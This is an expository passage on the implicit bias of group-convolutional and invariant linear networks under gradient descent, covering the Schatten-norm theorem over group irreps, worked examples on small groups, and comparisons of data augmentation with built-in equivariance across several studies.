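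The layer is equivariant. Suppose an element g moves the value of x at each u to gu. The output at gu depends on the entries at the positions guv, which now hold the values that were at uv, so the new output at gu equals the old output at u. This holds even if the group elements do not commute, because g multiplies u from the left and the filter index v multiplies it from the right.

The networks that Lawrence and colleagues analyse have L − 1 such layers, each with one filter that has a free value for every element of G, followed by a layer of free weights. As on the ring, the last layer can produce any β, so for any group the network represents the same functions as a fully connected linear network. The network is not invariant, and in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu object that its bias cannot explain why networks with true symmetry generalise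 better.

### Why the Fourier coefficients become matrices

On the ring, frequency k assigns the number exp(2πi·pk/4) to a shift by p places. Composing two shifts multiplies their numbers. A representation ρ keeps this property but uses matrices, assigning an invertible matrix ρ(u) to each group element u such that ρ(uv) = ρ(u)·ρ(v). It is irreducible, or an irrep, if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks at the same time. One can always choose coordinates in which the inverse of ρ(u) is its conjugate transpose, ρ(u)*.

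If all elements of the group commute, every irrep maps each element to a single number. Such irreps are not enough to distinguish all the elements when some do not commute, because numbers commute and so ρ(uv) = ρ(vu) even if uv and vu differ.

The smallest group in which the order of operations matters consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are the rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees and three reflections. Rotating the triangle by 120 degrees and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. This group has three irreps. One assigns 1 to every element, and another assigns +1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. The third consists of the 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect the triangle. Together the irreps have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 matrix entries, which equals the number of elements in the group, and this equality holds for every finite group.

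The Fourier coefficient of x at the irrep ρ is the matrix

x̂(ρ) = (1/√|G|) · the sum over all u of x(u)·ρ(u)*.

The Fourier coefficients also determine inner products. The inner product a·b equals the sum of d·tr(â(ρ)·b̂(ρ)*) over the irreps ρ, where d is the size of the matrices in ρ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

To see what a convolution does to these matrices, insert its definition into the Fourier transform and call the place uv by the new name s. Then u is s composed with the inverse of v, so ρ(u)* = ρ(v)·ρ(s)*. The double sum splits into a factor that contains only v and the filter and a factor that contains only s and the input. The result is that the convolution multiplies x̂(ρ) on the left by ŵ(ρ)*. Following a signal through all the layers gives

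β̂(ρ) = ŵ_1(ρ)·ŵ_2(ρ)···ŵ_L(ρ) at every irrep ρ.

The irreps remain separate, as the frequencies did, but within each irrep the layers multiply as matrices. In Fourier space the network is therefore a collection of small fully connected linear networks, one for each irrep, each with several inputs and outputs. Gunasekar and colleagues expected gradient descent to favor low-rank solutions in networks of this kind.

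### The penalty and the theorem

The sum of squared weights in one layer equals the sum over the irreps of d times the squared entries of ŵ(ρ). How small can the total over all layers be for a given β̂(ρ)? For two matrices A and B, the sum of the squared entries of both is at least twice the sum of the singular values of AB. This is the matrix form of u² + v² ≥ 2|uv|, and equality holds if both factors have the square roots of those singular values and their directions match. With L layers, each factor can have the L-th roots, which gives

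R(β) = L · the sum over the irreps of d·(σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + … ),

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the singular values of β̂(ρ).

The Schatten norm with power p is the p-th root of the sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to the power p. For p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and for p = 1 it is the nuclear norm. For p < 1 it violates the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a norm, and it favours low rank more strongly. R(β) is a monotone function of the Schatten norm with power 2/L of one large block-diagonal matrix, in which each β̂(ρ) appears d times.

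Lawrence and colleagues proved that the predictor of an L-layer linear group-convolutional network, trained by gradient descent on separable data with the exponential loss, converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise the Schatten norm of β̂ with power 2/L, subject to y·(β·x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

For a commutative group, each β̂(ρ) is a 1×1 matrix whose only singular value is |β̂(ρ)|, so the penalty is the sum of |β̂(ρ)|^(2/L). When the group is the group of shifts, this is the theorem for convolutional networks.

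### From conditions on the weights to a condition on the predictor

The proof starts from the first-order conditions on the weights, which Gunasekar and colleagues proved for every linear model whose predictor is a homogeneous polynomial in the weights. A product of convolutions is such a polynomial, so their result applies to any group, under the same convergence assumptions as before. The rest of the proof translates these conditions on the weights into conditions on β.

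Let z be the combination of support vectors that the gradient approaches, with each point multiplied by its label and by a non-negative coefficient. In the limit, the weights of each layer must point along the gradient of the output on z with respect to that layer. After a rescaling, this becomes at every irrep

ŵ_l = (ŵ_1···ŵ_(l−1))* · ẑ · (ŵ_(l+1)···ŵ_L)*.

Multiply the equation for layer l on the left by ŵ_l*, and the equation for layer l + 1 on the right by ŵ_(l+1)*. The right-hand sides are now identical, which leaves the recurrence

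ŵ_l*·ŵ_l = ŵ_(l+1)·ŵ_(l+1)*.

Neighbouring layers therefore have the same singular values, and their singular vectors match where the two matrices meet in the product. Applying the recurrence repeatedly reduces β̂·β̂* to (ŵ_1·ŵ_1*)^L, so each singular value of β̂ is the L-th power of a singular value that all the layers share.

What remains is to eliminate the weights. The equation for the first layer, multiplied on the right by ŵ_1*, becomes ẑ·β̂* = (β̂·β̂*)^(1/L). The last layer gives the mirror image, β̂*·ẑ = (β̂*·β̂)^(1/L). Now write β̂ = UΣV*, where Σ holds only the non-zero singular values. The two equations together say that

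ẑ = U·Σ^(2/L − 1)·V* + M,

where M acts only on directions that β̂ lacks. Up to a constant factor, the first term is the derivative of the sum of the singular values raised to the power 2/L. For more than two layers, the subgradients of that sum (the generalised derivatives that one uses where a function has a kink) have exactly this form, with M unrestricted. So z, a non-negative combination of support vectors, is a subgradient of the penalty at β, which is what being a stationary point means.

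With two layers, the subgradient condition also requires that no singular value of M exceed 1. The equations for the weights do not imply this, because they hold for a component missing from every layer even if including it would help. As with missing frequencies on the ring, the proof therefore requires analyzing how components grow during training.

### A worked case with matrices

For a single training point and two layers one can solve the equations of gradient flow. Start with a first filter that multiplies its input by a small number a and with final weights of zero. If the training point has x̂(ρ) = UΣV*, then at rescaled time τ

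β̂(ρ) = (a²/2)·U·sinh(2Στ)·V*.

The directions U and V never change. Each singular value grows at its own exponential rate, and the largest one among all the irreps eventually dominates.

On the triangle group, let x be 2 at the identity, −1 at the two other rotations, 1 at one reflection and 0 at the remaining two, with label +1. Its coefficients at the two one-dimensional irreps are 1/√6 and −1/√6. With the axes chosen along the mirror line of that reflection, the 2×2 coefficient is diagonal with entries 4/√6 and 2/√6. In the trained predictor only the direction with the value 4/√6 survives. Early on, at τ = 0.1, the smaller singular value in the same matrix is half the larger one, as in x, and by τ = 3 it is less than a hundredth of it. The network learns the direction of

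β = (1, −1/2, −1/2, 1, −1/2, −1/2)/4,

with the entries in the same order. Its output on x is (2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 1.

A rule that only picked the best irrep would have kept the whole 2×2 matrix. Scaled to output 1, that predictor has a two-layer penalty of 1.47, compared with 1.22 for the rank-one predictor. The fully connected network learns x/7, which has a penalty of 1.63. In this example, the rank-one predictor gives the identity and the reflection equal weight, although the training point has 2 at one and 1 at the other.

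In deep networks, the penalty raises the singular values to a small power, so their sizes hardly matter, and the factor d makes a rank-one 2×2 matrix add about twice as much to the penalty as a single number. At six layers, the predictor above has the same penalty as a constant predictor, and from seven layers on, the constant predictor has the lower penalty. A similar reversal happened on the ring at five layers.

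### Two groups of order four

To see the effect of changing only the group, we can keep the four-entry training point (3, 1, −1, −1) and label its entries with the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The group now consists of independent flips of the two bits. Flipping the second bit exchanges the first entry with the second and the third with the fourth. Flipping the first bit exchanges the first entry with the third and the second with the fourth. Doing any flip twice restores the original order, whereas a one-place shift on the ring must be done four times.

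The filter (1, 1, 0, 0) now replaces each entry with the average of itself and the entry whose index differs in the second bit. It turns (3, 1, −1, −1) into (2, 2, −1, −1), whereas on the ring it gave (2, 0, −1, 1). The two networks are otherwise the same, including in their number of weights and the set of functions they can represent.

The group commutes, so its irreps are numbers, and they are all +1 or −1. In place of waves, the Fourier transform uses the four patterns

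(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

The coefficient of x at each pattern is half the inner product of the two, which gives 1, 1, 3 and 1. The squares add up to 12, as they should. The cheapest way for a two-layer network to reach an output of 1 is to use only the pattern with coefficient 3, with β̂ = 1/3 there. Hence

β = (1, 1, −1, −1)/6,

whose output on x is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1. Gradient flow from the starting weights used before reaches it quickly: at τ = 1 each of the other three coefficients is less than a fiftieth of the leading one.

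The ring network learned (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) from the same point, and the fully connected network learned x/12. The table gives the penalty for each of these predictors in each two-layer network. In every column, the predictor with the smallest penalty is the one that column's network learns.

| Predictor | Fully connected | Shifts | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/12 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
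| (1, 1, −1, −1)/6 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Two new inputs distinguish the three classifiers. On (1, 0, 2, 0), the fully connected network outputs +0.08, the shift network −0.2 and the bit-flip network −0.17. On (0, 3, 2, 0), they output +0.08, −0.1 and +0.17, respectively. The fully connected network therefore labels both inputs +1, the shift network labels both −1, and the bit-flip network labels the first −1 and the second +1.

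Adding layers does not change which solution has the lowest penalty under bit flips. Every pattern needs exactly one coefficient, so no pattern gains an advantage as the number of coefficients matters more with depth. For three or more layers, the theorem still guarantees only a stationary point. This example has 15 stationary points, one for each non-empty set of patterns, compared with seven on the ring.

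Changing the first entry of the training point from 3 to 1 gives (1, 1, −1, −1). This is one of the four patterns, so the bit-flip network learns a multiple of it. Its coefficients on the ring are (0, 1 − i, 0, 1 + i). Only the mirrored pair 1 and 3 is nonzero, so the shift network has no smaller coefficient to drop. Both networks learn x/4, and so does the fully connected network, since x/4 is the shortest predictor with output 1. The three architectures still have different penalties, but for this training point the same predictor minimizes all of them.

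With one training point and two layers, a convolutional network over a commutative group keeps the point's largest Fourier coefficients and suppresses the others. It can reach the same solution as a fully connected network only if all the point's non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude. Whether and how the architecture changes the solution therefore depends on the data.

### Infinite groups

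The rotations of a sphere form an infinite group, and a filter with a free value for each rotation would need infinitely many weights. Lawrence and colleagues study band-limited networks, whose inputs and filters contain only a finite set of irreps. The irreps of the rotation group have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on. A filter limited to the first three has 1² + 3² + 5² = 35 coefficients, which training adjusts.

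Convolution never moves a signal from one irrep to another, so a band-limited input stays within its band in every layer. An average over the group replaces the sum in the Fourier transform. The proof then involves a finite list of matrices, as before, and the limit is again a stationary point of the Schatten norm with power 2/L. The theorem does not cover irreps outside the band, because the designer excludes them before training starts.

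### Sparse in Fourier space, spread out in real space

A predictor with few Fourier components cannot be concentrated on a few entries. For a function f on a finite group, let r be the sum over the irreps of d times the rank of f̂(ρ). For a commuting group this is the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients. The uncertainty principle is the inequality

(number of non-zero entries of f) · r ≥ |G|.

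Suppose f has k non-zero entries, and the copies of f moved by the elements of the group G span a space of dimension r. A counting argument proves that r is at least |G|/k. We choose copies one at a time, each non-zero somewhere all the earlier ones are zero, until they cover the whole group. Each copy covers at most k elements, so we choose at least |G|/k of them. None is a linear combination of the earlier ones, because it is non-zero somewhere they are all zero. The chosen copies are therefore linearly independent, so r is at least their number.

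The predictors (1/3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1)/6 both reach the bound exactly. The first has one non-zero entry and four non-zero coefficients under either group of order four, while the second has four non-zero entries and one non-zero coefficient under bit flips.

Trained predictors seldom contain exact zeros, so a version that bounds the size of the entries is more useful. No entry of f can exceed 1/√|G| times the sum, over the irreps, of d times the total of the singular values of f̂(ρ), because the matrices ρ(u) do not stretch vectors. A two-layer network minimises twice this sum, so training also limits how large any entry of the predictor can be. In the bit-flip example the bound is half of 1/3, or 1/6, and every entry has exactly this size.

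In the slides for their conference talk, also called *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, Dienes, Georgiev and colleagues (the same four people, with a different first author) note that if the rank in Fourier space stays constant as the group grows, the number of non-zero entries in real space has to grow with the group. Full-width group convolutions are therefore a poor match for tasks in which a small patch of the input decides the label, though they may suit tasks in which the label depends on a pattern across the whole input.

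### What the experiments measured

Lawrence and colleagues first tested linear networks, for which the theorem makes a definite prediction, over a variety of groups. One example in the slides of Dienes and colleagues is a three-layer network over the dihedral group of order 64, the rotations and reflections of a regular 32-sided polygon, trained by stochastic gradient descent. Because the networks are linear, one can multiply out the layers at any stage of training and compare the size of β in real space with the size of its Fourier matrices.

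Group-convolutional networks and other architectures were trained on the same data for comparison. The group-convolutional networks ended with sparse, low-rank Fourier coefficients. As expected from the theory, they had small Fourier norms, while the other architectures had small real-space norms.

Dihedral groups are a limited test of the theorem's claim about rank. Their irreps have size 1 or 2, so a non-zero coefficient can only have rank 1 or 2. A dihedral group of order 64, for example, has four irreps of size 1 and 15 of size 2. Most of the observable compression comes from the coefficients of whole irreps becoming zero, which also happens in commutative groups. Groups with larger irreps would be a better test because their coefficients can have a wider range of ranks.

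The theorem does not apply to networks with ReLU units. A ReLU sets some entries of a hidden layer to zero, position by position, which mixes the irreps that the convolutions had kept apart. Near a given input, though, the same units usually remain active, so the network responds to small changes in the input like a linear network whose weight vector is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Lawrence and colleagues examined nonlinear networks locally in this way.

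The local predictors showed regularisation patterns similar to those of the linear networks. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the linear tests. A nonlinear network has a different local predictor in each region of the input space, and a small Schatten norm in every region does not mean that the whole function minimises any one penalty. There is also no derived prediction for how small the norm should be.

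Lawrence and colleagues attribute the low rank to the architecture rather than the task. The comparison supports this for the linear networks, which share the same task, loss and set of available functions and differ only in parameterisation. This design can identify the source of a difference between networks, but it cannot rule out that the task also affects the result. For the point (1, 1, −1, −1), changing the architecture does not change the predictor. The largest singular values of the data also determine which irreps survive.

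The inference is less secure for nonlinear networks because the architectures may also differ in which functions they can represent, as with the two image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues. Separating the two effects would require comparing architectures that can represent the same functions.

These measurements record norms and ranks during training, not accuracy on new data. In their slides, Dienes and colleagues call the implication for generalisation "problem-dependent" and suggest efficient storage as a possible use of low rank. Storing a rank-one d × d matrix takes about 2d numbers instead of d². The two-group example fits this caution, since the training point (3, 1, −1, −1) does not indicate whether shifts, bit flips or neither describe the process that produced the labels.

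### When the task contains the group

Low-rank irrep coefficients can also arise in a network that has no group convolution. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer to take two group elements, g and h, and output their product gh. Each input is a one-hot vector, so the encoding carries no information about how the elements combine. For the integers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p, the task is modular addition, which researchers have often used to study what networks learn internally.

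Each hidden unit has three weight vectors with one entry per group element: θ_1 for the first input, θ_2 for the second and ξ for the output. For the pair (g, h), the unit computes (θ_1(g) + θ_2(h))² and adds ξ, scaled by a multiple of this value, to the output scores. He and colleagues trained the network on all pairs.

The square contains the cross term 2·θ_1(g)·θ_2(h). While the scores are small, lowering the loss amounts to raising the sum of θ_1(g)·θ_2(h)·ξ(gh) over the whole table, apart from a part that belongs to the constant irrep. The other terms of the square cancel, because they add the same amount on average to the right answer as to the wrong ones. In Fourier space the remaining sum is proportional to

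the sum over the non-constant irreps of d·tr(ξ̂(ρ)*·θ̂_2(ρ)·θ̂_1(ρ)).

This network also multiplies Fourier matrices at each irrep, but it does so because the correct answer is gh. In the group-convolutional network, the product arises because every layer is a convolution. If the labels were replaced with an arbitrary table, this network would lose the product even though its architecture stayed the same.

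He and colleagues fix the length of each of the three vectors at 1 and train only their directions. They prove that, from almost every random start, each unit ends with a single non-constant irrep (together with its complex conjugate), where its three coefficient matrices have rank one. Each of these matrices is also a positive multiple of a product of the other two, with conjugate transposes where needed.

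A small calculation shows why training favours concentration in a single singular direction. Suppose that the three layers have matching singular values s_i and that the length constraint fixes the sum of their squares at 1. The quantity to maximise is then the sum of their cubes, which is 1 for a single direction and 0.71 for an even split between two directions of the same irrep. The even split is an unstable equilibrium, because a direction with a slightly larger singular value also grows faster. Most of the proof shows that every mixed or higher-rank equilibrium is either unstable in this way or reachable only from exceptional starting weights.

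The theorem describes gradient flow on an approximate loss that is accurate when the output scores are small. He and colleagues bound the distance to training on the true loss for any fixed length of time, but the bound grows with time, so it does not extend the theorem, which concerns the limit of infinite time, to the true loss. They also train in two stages, first the directions of the weights and then their overall scale. In the second stage, the loss goes to zero if the network already ranks the right answer first for every pair. They prove that sufficiently wide networks achieve this ranking for commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the constant one. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

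The main experiment uses a non-commutative group of 21 elements with three irreps of size 1 and two of size 3. Low rank is a stronger constraint here than in a dihedral group, whose irreps have size at most 2. In the 20 units shown, the coefficients are concentrated in one conjugate pair of irreps. The ratio of the second singular value to the first falls towards zero during training, and the network reaches perfect accuracy on the group's multiplication table.

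In this case, the individual units are low-rank, but the function the network computes is not. Different units learn different irreps. For the commutative groups covered by their proof, He and colleagues derive the combined output, in which the score is highest at gh and has two smaller peaks at g² and h². The network needs several irreps because one alone could not produce such a sharp peak, by the same uncertainty principle that spreads out the predictor of a group-convolutional network.

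The two settings also differ in what selects the irrep. In the two-layer linear network with one training point, it is the largest singular value of that point. In the composition task, the random starting weights strongly influence the choice. In an experiment with the permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that units settled more often on higher-dimensional irreps, even though a low-dimensional irrep could reach a higher value of the sum that training maximises. Random weights start with more of their magnitude in the higher-dimensional irreps, and training amplifies this difference.

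Finding rank-one irrep coefficients in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that its architecture caused them. The linear experiments of Lawrence and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare architectures on the same data. The result of He and colleagues does not yet establish how well a network of this kind would compose pairs of elements missing from its training table.

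## Networks forced to be invariant, and training on transformed copies

Chen and Zhu object that the group-convolutional networks are not truly invariant because their final layer has free weights. That layer is there because, without it, a linear network whose input has one entry per group element could use only the average of the input. In the example of shifts on the ring, the average of (3, 1, −1, −1) is 0.5, and the only shift-invariant linear predictor with output 1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It also outputs 1 on (3, −1, 1, −1), which is not a shift of the training point. A classifier of patterns on a ring needs to ignore only where a pattern starts, but this predictor ignores the order of the entries. A nonlinear network could distinguish the two inputs by the sizes of their Fourier coefficients, which are 1, 2.24, 1 and 2.24 for the first and 1, 1, 3 and 1 for the second.

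Chen and Zhu keep the invariance but change the inputs. They study vectors under group actions that let an invariant predictor depend on more than the average of the entries. For example, if the group acting on four entries contains only the identity and the swap of the first two, a predictor is invariant whenever β_1 = β_2, and β_3 and β_4 can take any values.

### The widest margin among invariant classifiers

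The networks in their theorem are linear steerable networks. Each layer is a weighted sum of fixed equivariant maps, and training adjusts the weights. The first layer must apply the same learned filters to every transformed copy of the input, so that the network can produce every invariant predictor. The designer may choose how the group acts on the later layers. Group-convolutional networks that average over the group before the final output are a special case.

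Let x̄ be the average of all the transformed copies of x. An invariant network f gives every copy the same output, so f(x) is the average of its outputs on the copies. Because f is also linear, that average is f(x̄). The output therefore depends on x only through x̄, and we can write it as x̄·(Wm), where the columns of W are the filters of the first layer and the vector m comes from the later layers.

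From here the proof for fully connected networks applies with x̄ in place of x, so Wm converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier for the averaged inputs. That classifier is a combination of averaged inputs, so it is already invariant if the transformations preserve length. The direction of β then converges to the solution of

minimise ‖β‖² subject to β being invariant and y·(β·x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

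Chen and Zhu assume a finite group and a loss that falls below 1 at some point in training. The second assumption implies that some invariant classifier separates the data, so the assumption fails if (3, 1, −1, −1) is labeled +1 and its swapped copy is labeled −1.

The result does not depend on the number of layers or the choice of hidden layers. In the terms of Sterkenburg and colleagues, the architecture works here by restriction and adds no preference. It excludes predictors that are not invariant, and among the rest gradient descent picks the one it would pick for a bare linear classifier.

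For the swap of the first two entries, the average of (3, 1, −1, −1) and (1, 3, −1, −1) is (2, 2, −1, −1), whose squared length is 10. The invariant network therefore learns the direction of

β = (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1),

which outputs 1 on both copies. The fully connected network's predictor x/12 outputs 1 on the training point and 0.67 on its swapped copy. On some inputs it even gives the two copies different labels: its output is +0.42 on (2, −1, 0, 0) and −0.08 on (−1, 2, 0, 0), while the invariant predictor outputs 0.1·2 = 0.2 on both.

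### The same classifier from transformed copies

One can also leave the architecture unconstrained and add every transformed copy of each example to the training set. Chen and Zhu prove that a fully connected linear network trained this way converges to the same direction as the invariant network trained on the original data, provided the transformations preserve length.

This follows from the properties of β, the shortest vector that classifies all the copies correctly with output of magnitude at least 1. Applying a group element to β gives a vector of the same length that meets the same constraints, because the group element only permutes the copies. The average of all these vectors also meets the constraints, and it is shorter than β unless they are all equal. No vector shorter than β meets the constraints, so they are all equal and β is invariant. An invariant β gives the same output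 on every copy of a point, so the extra copies add no constraints beyond those from the original points.

The fully connected network thus also learns (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1) when trained on both (3, 1, −1, −1) and (1, 3, −1, −1).

The agreement holds only in the limit. The steerable network is invariant throughout training, while the fully connected one may become invariant very slowly. Consider a bare linear classifier trained on both copies from a β whose first two entries differ slightly. Solving the gradient flow equations shows that this difference shrinks in proportion to exp(−m/5), where m is the average output on the two copies. If m starts at zero, it reaches 10 at a time of about 1,100, when the difference is still about a seventh of its initial size. The result also requires training on every copy of every point at each step, whereas engineers usually draw transformations at random.

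The condition on length also matters. Chen and Zhu give the example of a transformation that sends (a, b) to (−a, 2a + b). Applying it twice restores the original vector, so it forms a group with the identity, but it turns the training point (1, 2) into the much longer (−1, 4). The average of the two points is (0, 3), and the invariant network learns the direction of (1/3, 1/3), which gives an output of 1 on both. The fully connected network trained on both points learns the direction of (0.2, 0.4), which gives outputs of 1 and 1.4. The longer copy is too far from the decision boundary to be a support vector, so the network learns the same direction as it would without that copy. Chen and Zhu show that using an inner product that takes the group into account restores the agreement between the two networks.

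### Margins and bounds on the error

The invariant network's margin on the set of all copies is always at least as wide as that of a fully connected network trained on the original points alone. This is because, by the agreement above, the invariant network finds the widest possible margin on that set. In the example, its margin on both copies is √10 ≈ 3.16, compared with 8/√12 ≈ 2.31 for the fully connected network's solution, x/12. On the original training point alone, the fully connected network has the wider margin, 3.46 compared with 3.16.

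Chen and Zhu turn the margin into a bound on the error on new data. Earlier bounds for symmetric networks compared architectures whose weights had the same norm, without showing that training reaches such weights. Suppose that a point and its transformed copies are equally likely with the same label, and that some invariant β_0 satisfies y·(β_0·x) ≥ 1 for every possible input. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of n training points, the error rate of the trained invariant network is at most

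2·R̄·‖β_0‖/√n + √(log(1/p)/(2n)),

where R̄ is the greatest length of an averaged input. The bound for the fully connected network has the greatest length R of an unaveraged input in place of R̄. Averaging never makes a vector longer if the transformations preserve length, so the invariant network's bound is never the larger one.

The improvement depends on how much averaging shortens the inputs, and a larger group does not guarantee a larger improvement. If every input has the same lengths as in the swap example and β_0 is (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), the first term of the bound for 100 training points is 0.20 with the constraint and 0.22 without it. If the inputs are already invariant, there is no improvement. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the error is lower. The comparison is with a fully connected network trained without the transformed copies. If that network is trained on all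 of them, it ends at the same predictor as the constrained network, so the same guarantee applies.

### Does the agreement survive in other networks?

Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, study regression with squared error, several outputs and a hidden layer narrow enough to limit the rank of the predictor matrix. This limit makes the set of available functions non-convex, so training could in principle get stuck. They compare an invariant architecture, full data augmentation and a penalty on the non-invariant part of the matrix. For length-preserving transformations, the invariant architecture and data augmentation have the same stationary points in the space of functions, which are the global minimum and saddles. The penalty generally adds more saddles, and its minimum approaches that of the invariant architecture as the penalty grows.

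Augmentation has this effect because averaging the squared error over the group separates the invariant part of the matrix from the rest. All transformed copies of an input have the same label, so the non-invariant part cannot help predict it and only adds to the error. Removing that part never raises the rank, so the matrix still meets the rank limit set by the narrow layer.

Duan and Montúfar tested this on 1,000 small images of handwritten digits (without the digit 9, which looks like a rotated 6) and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Late in training, the network trained on augmented data and the invariant network reached similar accuracy after a similar number of passes through the data, but the augmented network needed four times as many examples and about four times as many weights. The non-invariant part of its matrix first grew, then declined towards zero. They warn that the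 agreement depends on the loss and on linearity, and cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which ReLU networks failed to learn genuine invariance from augmented data.

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) proves a weaker, local agreement for nonlinear networks. When every layer is equivariant, the gradient of the fully augmented loss equals the gradient for the equivariant architecture. An augmented network that starts with equivariant layers therefore keeps them equivariant during training, and among such weights it has the same stationary points as the equivariant architecture. The result requires a loss that respects the symmetry and an architecture that can express the transformed version of each of its layers. Square filters meet the second condition for rotations by 90 degrees.

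But the equivariant set may be unstable. An example is a network with one weight a and output (a·x)², trained with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both labeled 1. If the equivariant architecture requires the hidden value a·x to stay the same when x changes sign, then a must be 0 and the network always outputs zero. The augmented loss, (a² − 1)², also has zero gradient at a = 0, but from any other start, however close to zero, training moves a to 1 or −1. The hidden value then changes sign with x, so the network has left the equivariant set, but its output x² is still invariant and fits the data.

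Nordenfors and Flinth prove that the set attracts the augmented network if the penalty on distance from the set is strong enough. In their experiment, they started small convolutional networks near the set and trained them on handwritten digits, some with random 90-degree rotations and some without. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the augmented networks stayed close to the set while the others drifted away. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the augmented networks drifted away too. The experiment tracked weights, so it does not show which networks classify best.

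Averaging the predictions of many nonlinear networks can give exact equivariance. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) shows that if the prior and the initial distribution are both invariant, training on all transformed copies keeps the distribution invariant. The averaged prediction is then exactly equivariant at every step, although a single network drawn from the distribution need not be. The theorem covers families of distributions that contain the transformed versions of all their members, such as independent normal distributions under permutations of the weights. If the average uses only T sampled networks, the bound on the additional equivariance error shrinks like 1/√T.

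The loss function also affects how far symmetric data constrain the path of training. Gradient flow on a deep linear network conserves the difference between neighbouring layers' squared norms, and such conserved quantities help to determine where training ends. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) prove that data with a finite symmetry generically add no further conserved quantities under the exponential or logistic loss, but can do so under squared error. One example is a linear predictor β with two entries, trained on every copy of a point under sign changes and swaps of the point's entries, all with the same label. The squared error then depends only on the length of β, so training shrinks β towards zero without changing the ratio of its entries. Training on the same copies with the exponential loss generally changes this ratio.

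### Data that contain their own rotations

Some training sets naturally contain transformed copies. A turbulent flow has eddies in many orientations, so a network trained on it may learn to treat rotated patterns alike. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) call this implicit data augmentation in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*. They trained networks to reconstruct a detailed velocity field from a coarse one in a simulated channel. They then measured the equivariance error, which is the difference between the network's output for a rotated input and the rotated version of its output for the original input. They used the 24 rotations of a cube, which map the simulation's grid exactly onto itself.

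The equivariance error of an ordinary convolutional network trained without added rotations fell as the training set grew. It fell faster for data from the middle of the channel, where orientations are more evenly mixed, than for data from near a wall. With 1,500 training samples, the error was 0.0034 in the middle and 0.017 near the wall. The task is harder near the wall, but the ratio of equivariance error to prediction error is also higher there, about 3.0 compared with 1.8 in the middle. Adding random rotations reduced the equivariance error further, to 0.0020 in the middle and 0.0055 near the wall.

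McConkey and colleagues also trained a network with the symmetry built in. It had 246,000 weights, compared with 1.79 million for the ordinary one, and took a similar time to train. Its prediction errors were the lowest or tied for the lowest in every test, but the differences from the augmented network were small.

| Mean absolute error (×10⁻³), trained mid-channel | Ordinary | Augmented | Equivariant |
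|---|---|---|---|
| Later times in the same flow | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Flow with five times the Reynolds number | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Near the wall | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The equivariant network's error is about 6 percent lower than the augmented network's on the familiar flow and about 2 percent lower on the two unfamiliar ones. McConkey and colleagues describe the advantage as growing on unfamiliar flows, but these figures do not show that. The clearer benefit is that the equivariant network needs about a seventh of the weights.

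### When some orientations are more common than others

Chen and Zhu's bound assumes that transformed copies are as likely as the originals. In many datasets they are not, even when they have the same correct label. Mugs, for example, mostly appear upright in photographs, while baseballs appear in every orientation. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, test for this by randomly transforming half of a dataset and training a small network to recognise which examples they transformed. If all orientations are equally common, no network can be right more than half the time. For handwritten digits and four rotations, the highest possible score is 87.5 percent, because a quarter of the random rotations leave the image unchanged.

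The digits scored 86.9 percent, close to that limit. QM9, a collection of small molecules, scored 98.3 percent, probably because the software that generated the molecules' shapes aligned them. ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, scored 93.9 percent. By this measure, all three have strongly preferred orientations.

On ModelNet40's original test shapes, a network trained without rotations classified 78.1 percent correctly, compared with 62.0 percent for one trained with rotations and 60.1 percent for an equivariant one. Orientation helps to identify these objects, and both training with rotations and equivariance discard it. On randomly rotated test shapes, the first network scored only 16.9 percent, while the network trained with rotations scored 62.4 percent. Which network is better therefore depends on whether objects will be rotated in use.

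For molecules, the symmetric methods helped even on test data in the original orientations. On the QM7b dataset, augmentation reduced the average error for the dipole moment (a vector that describes how charge is distributed) from 0.100 to 0.052 atomic units, and an equivariant network reached 0.041. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether orientation carries information about the label. On ModelNet40, a model that received only the orientation identified 12.5 percent of objects, against 8.9 percent after random rotation. For the QM9 properties they tried, knowing the orientation reduced the error by only a few percent. When they rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis, the unconstrained network beat the equivariant one.

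This does not explain why symmetry helps so much on data that are already aligned. One possibility, which Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that small parts of a molecule still occur in many orientations. When they applied their test to fragments of QM9 molecules, the score dropped from 98.3 to 65.9 percent. They have not shown that this variety of orientations causes the improvement.

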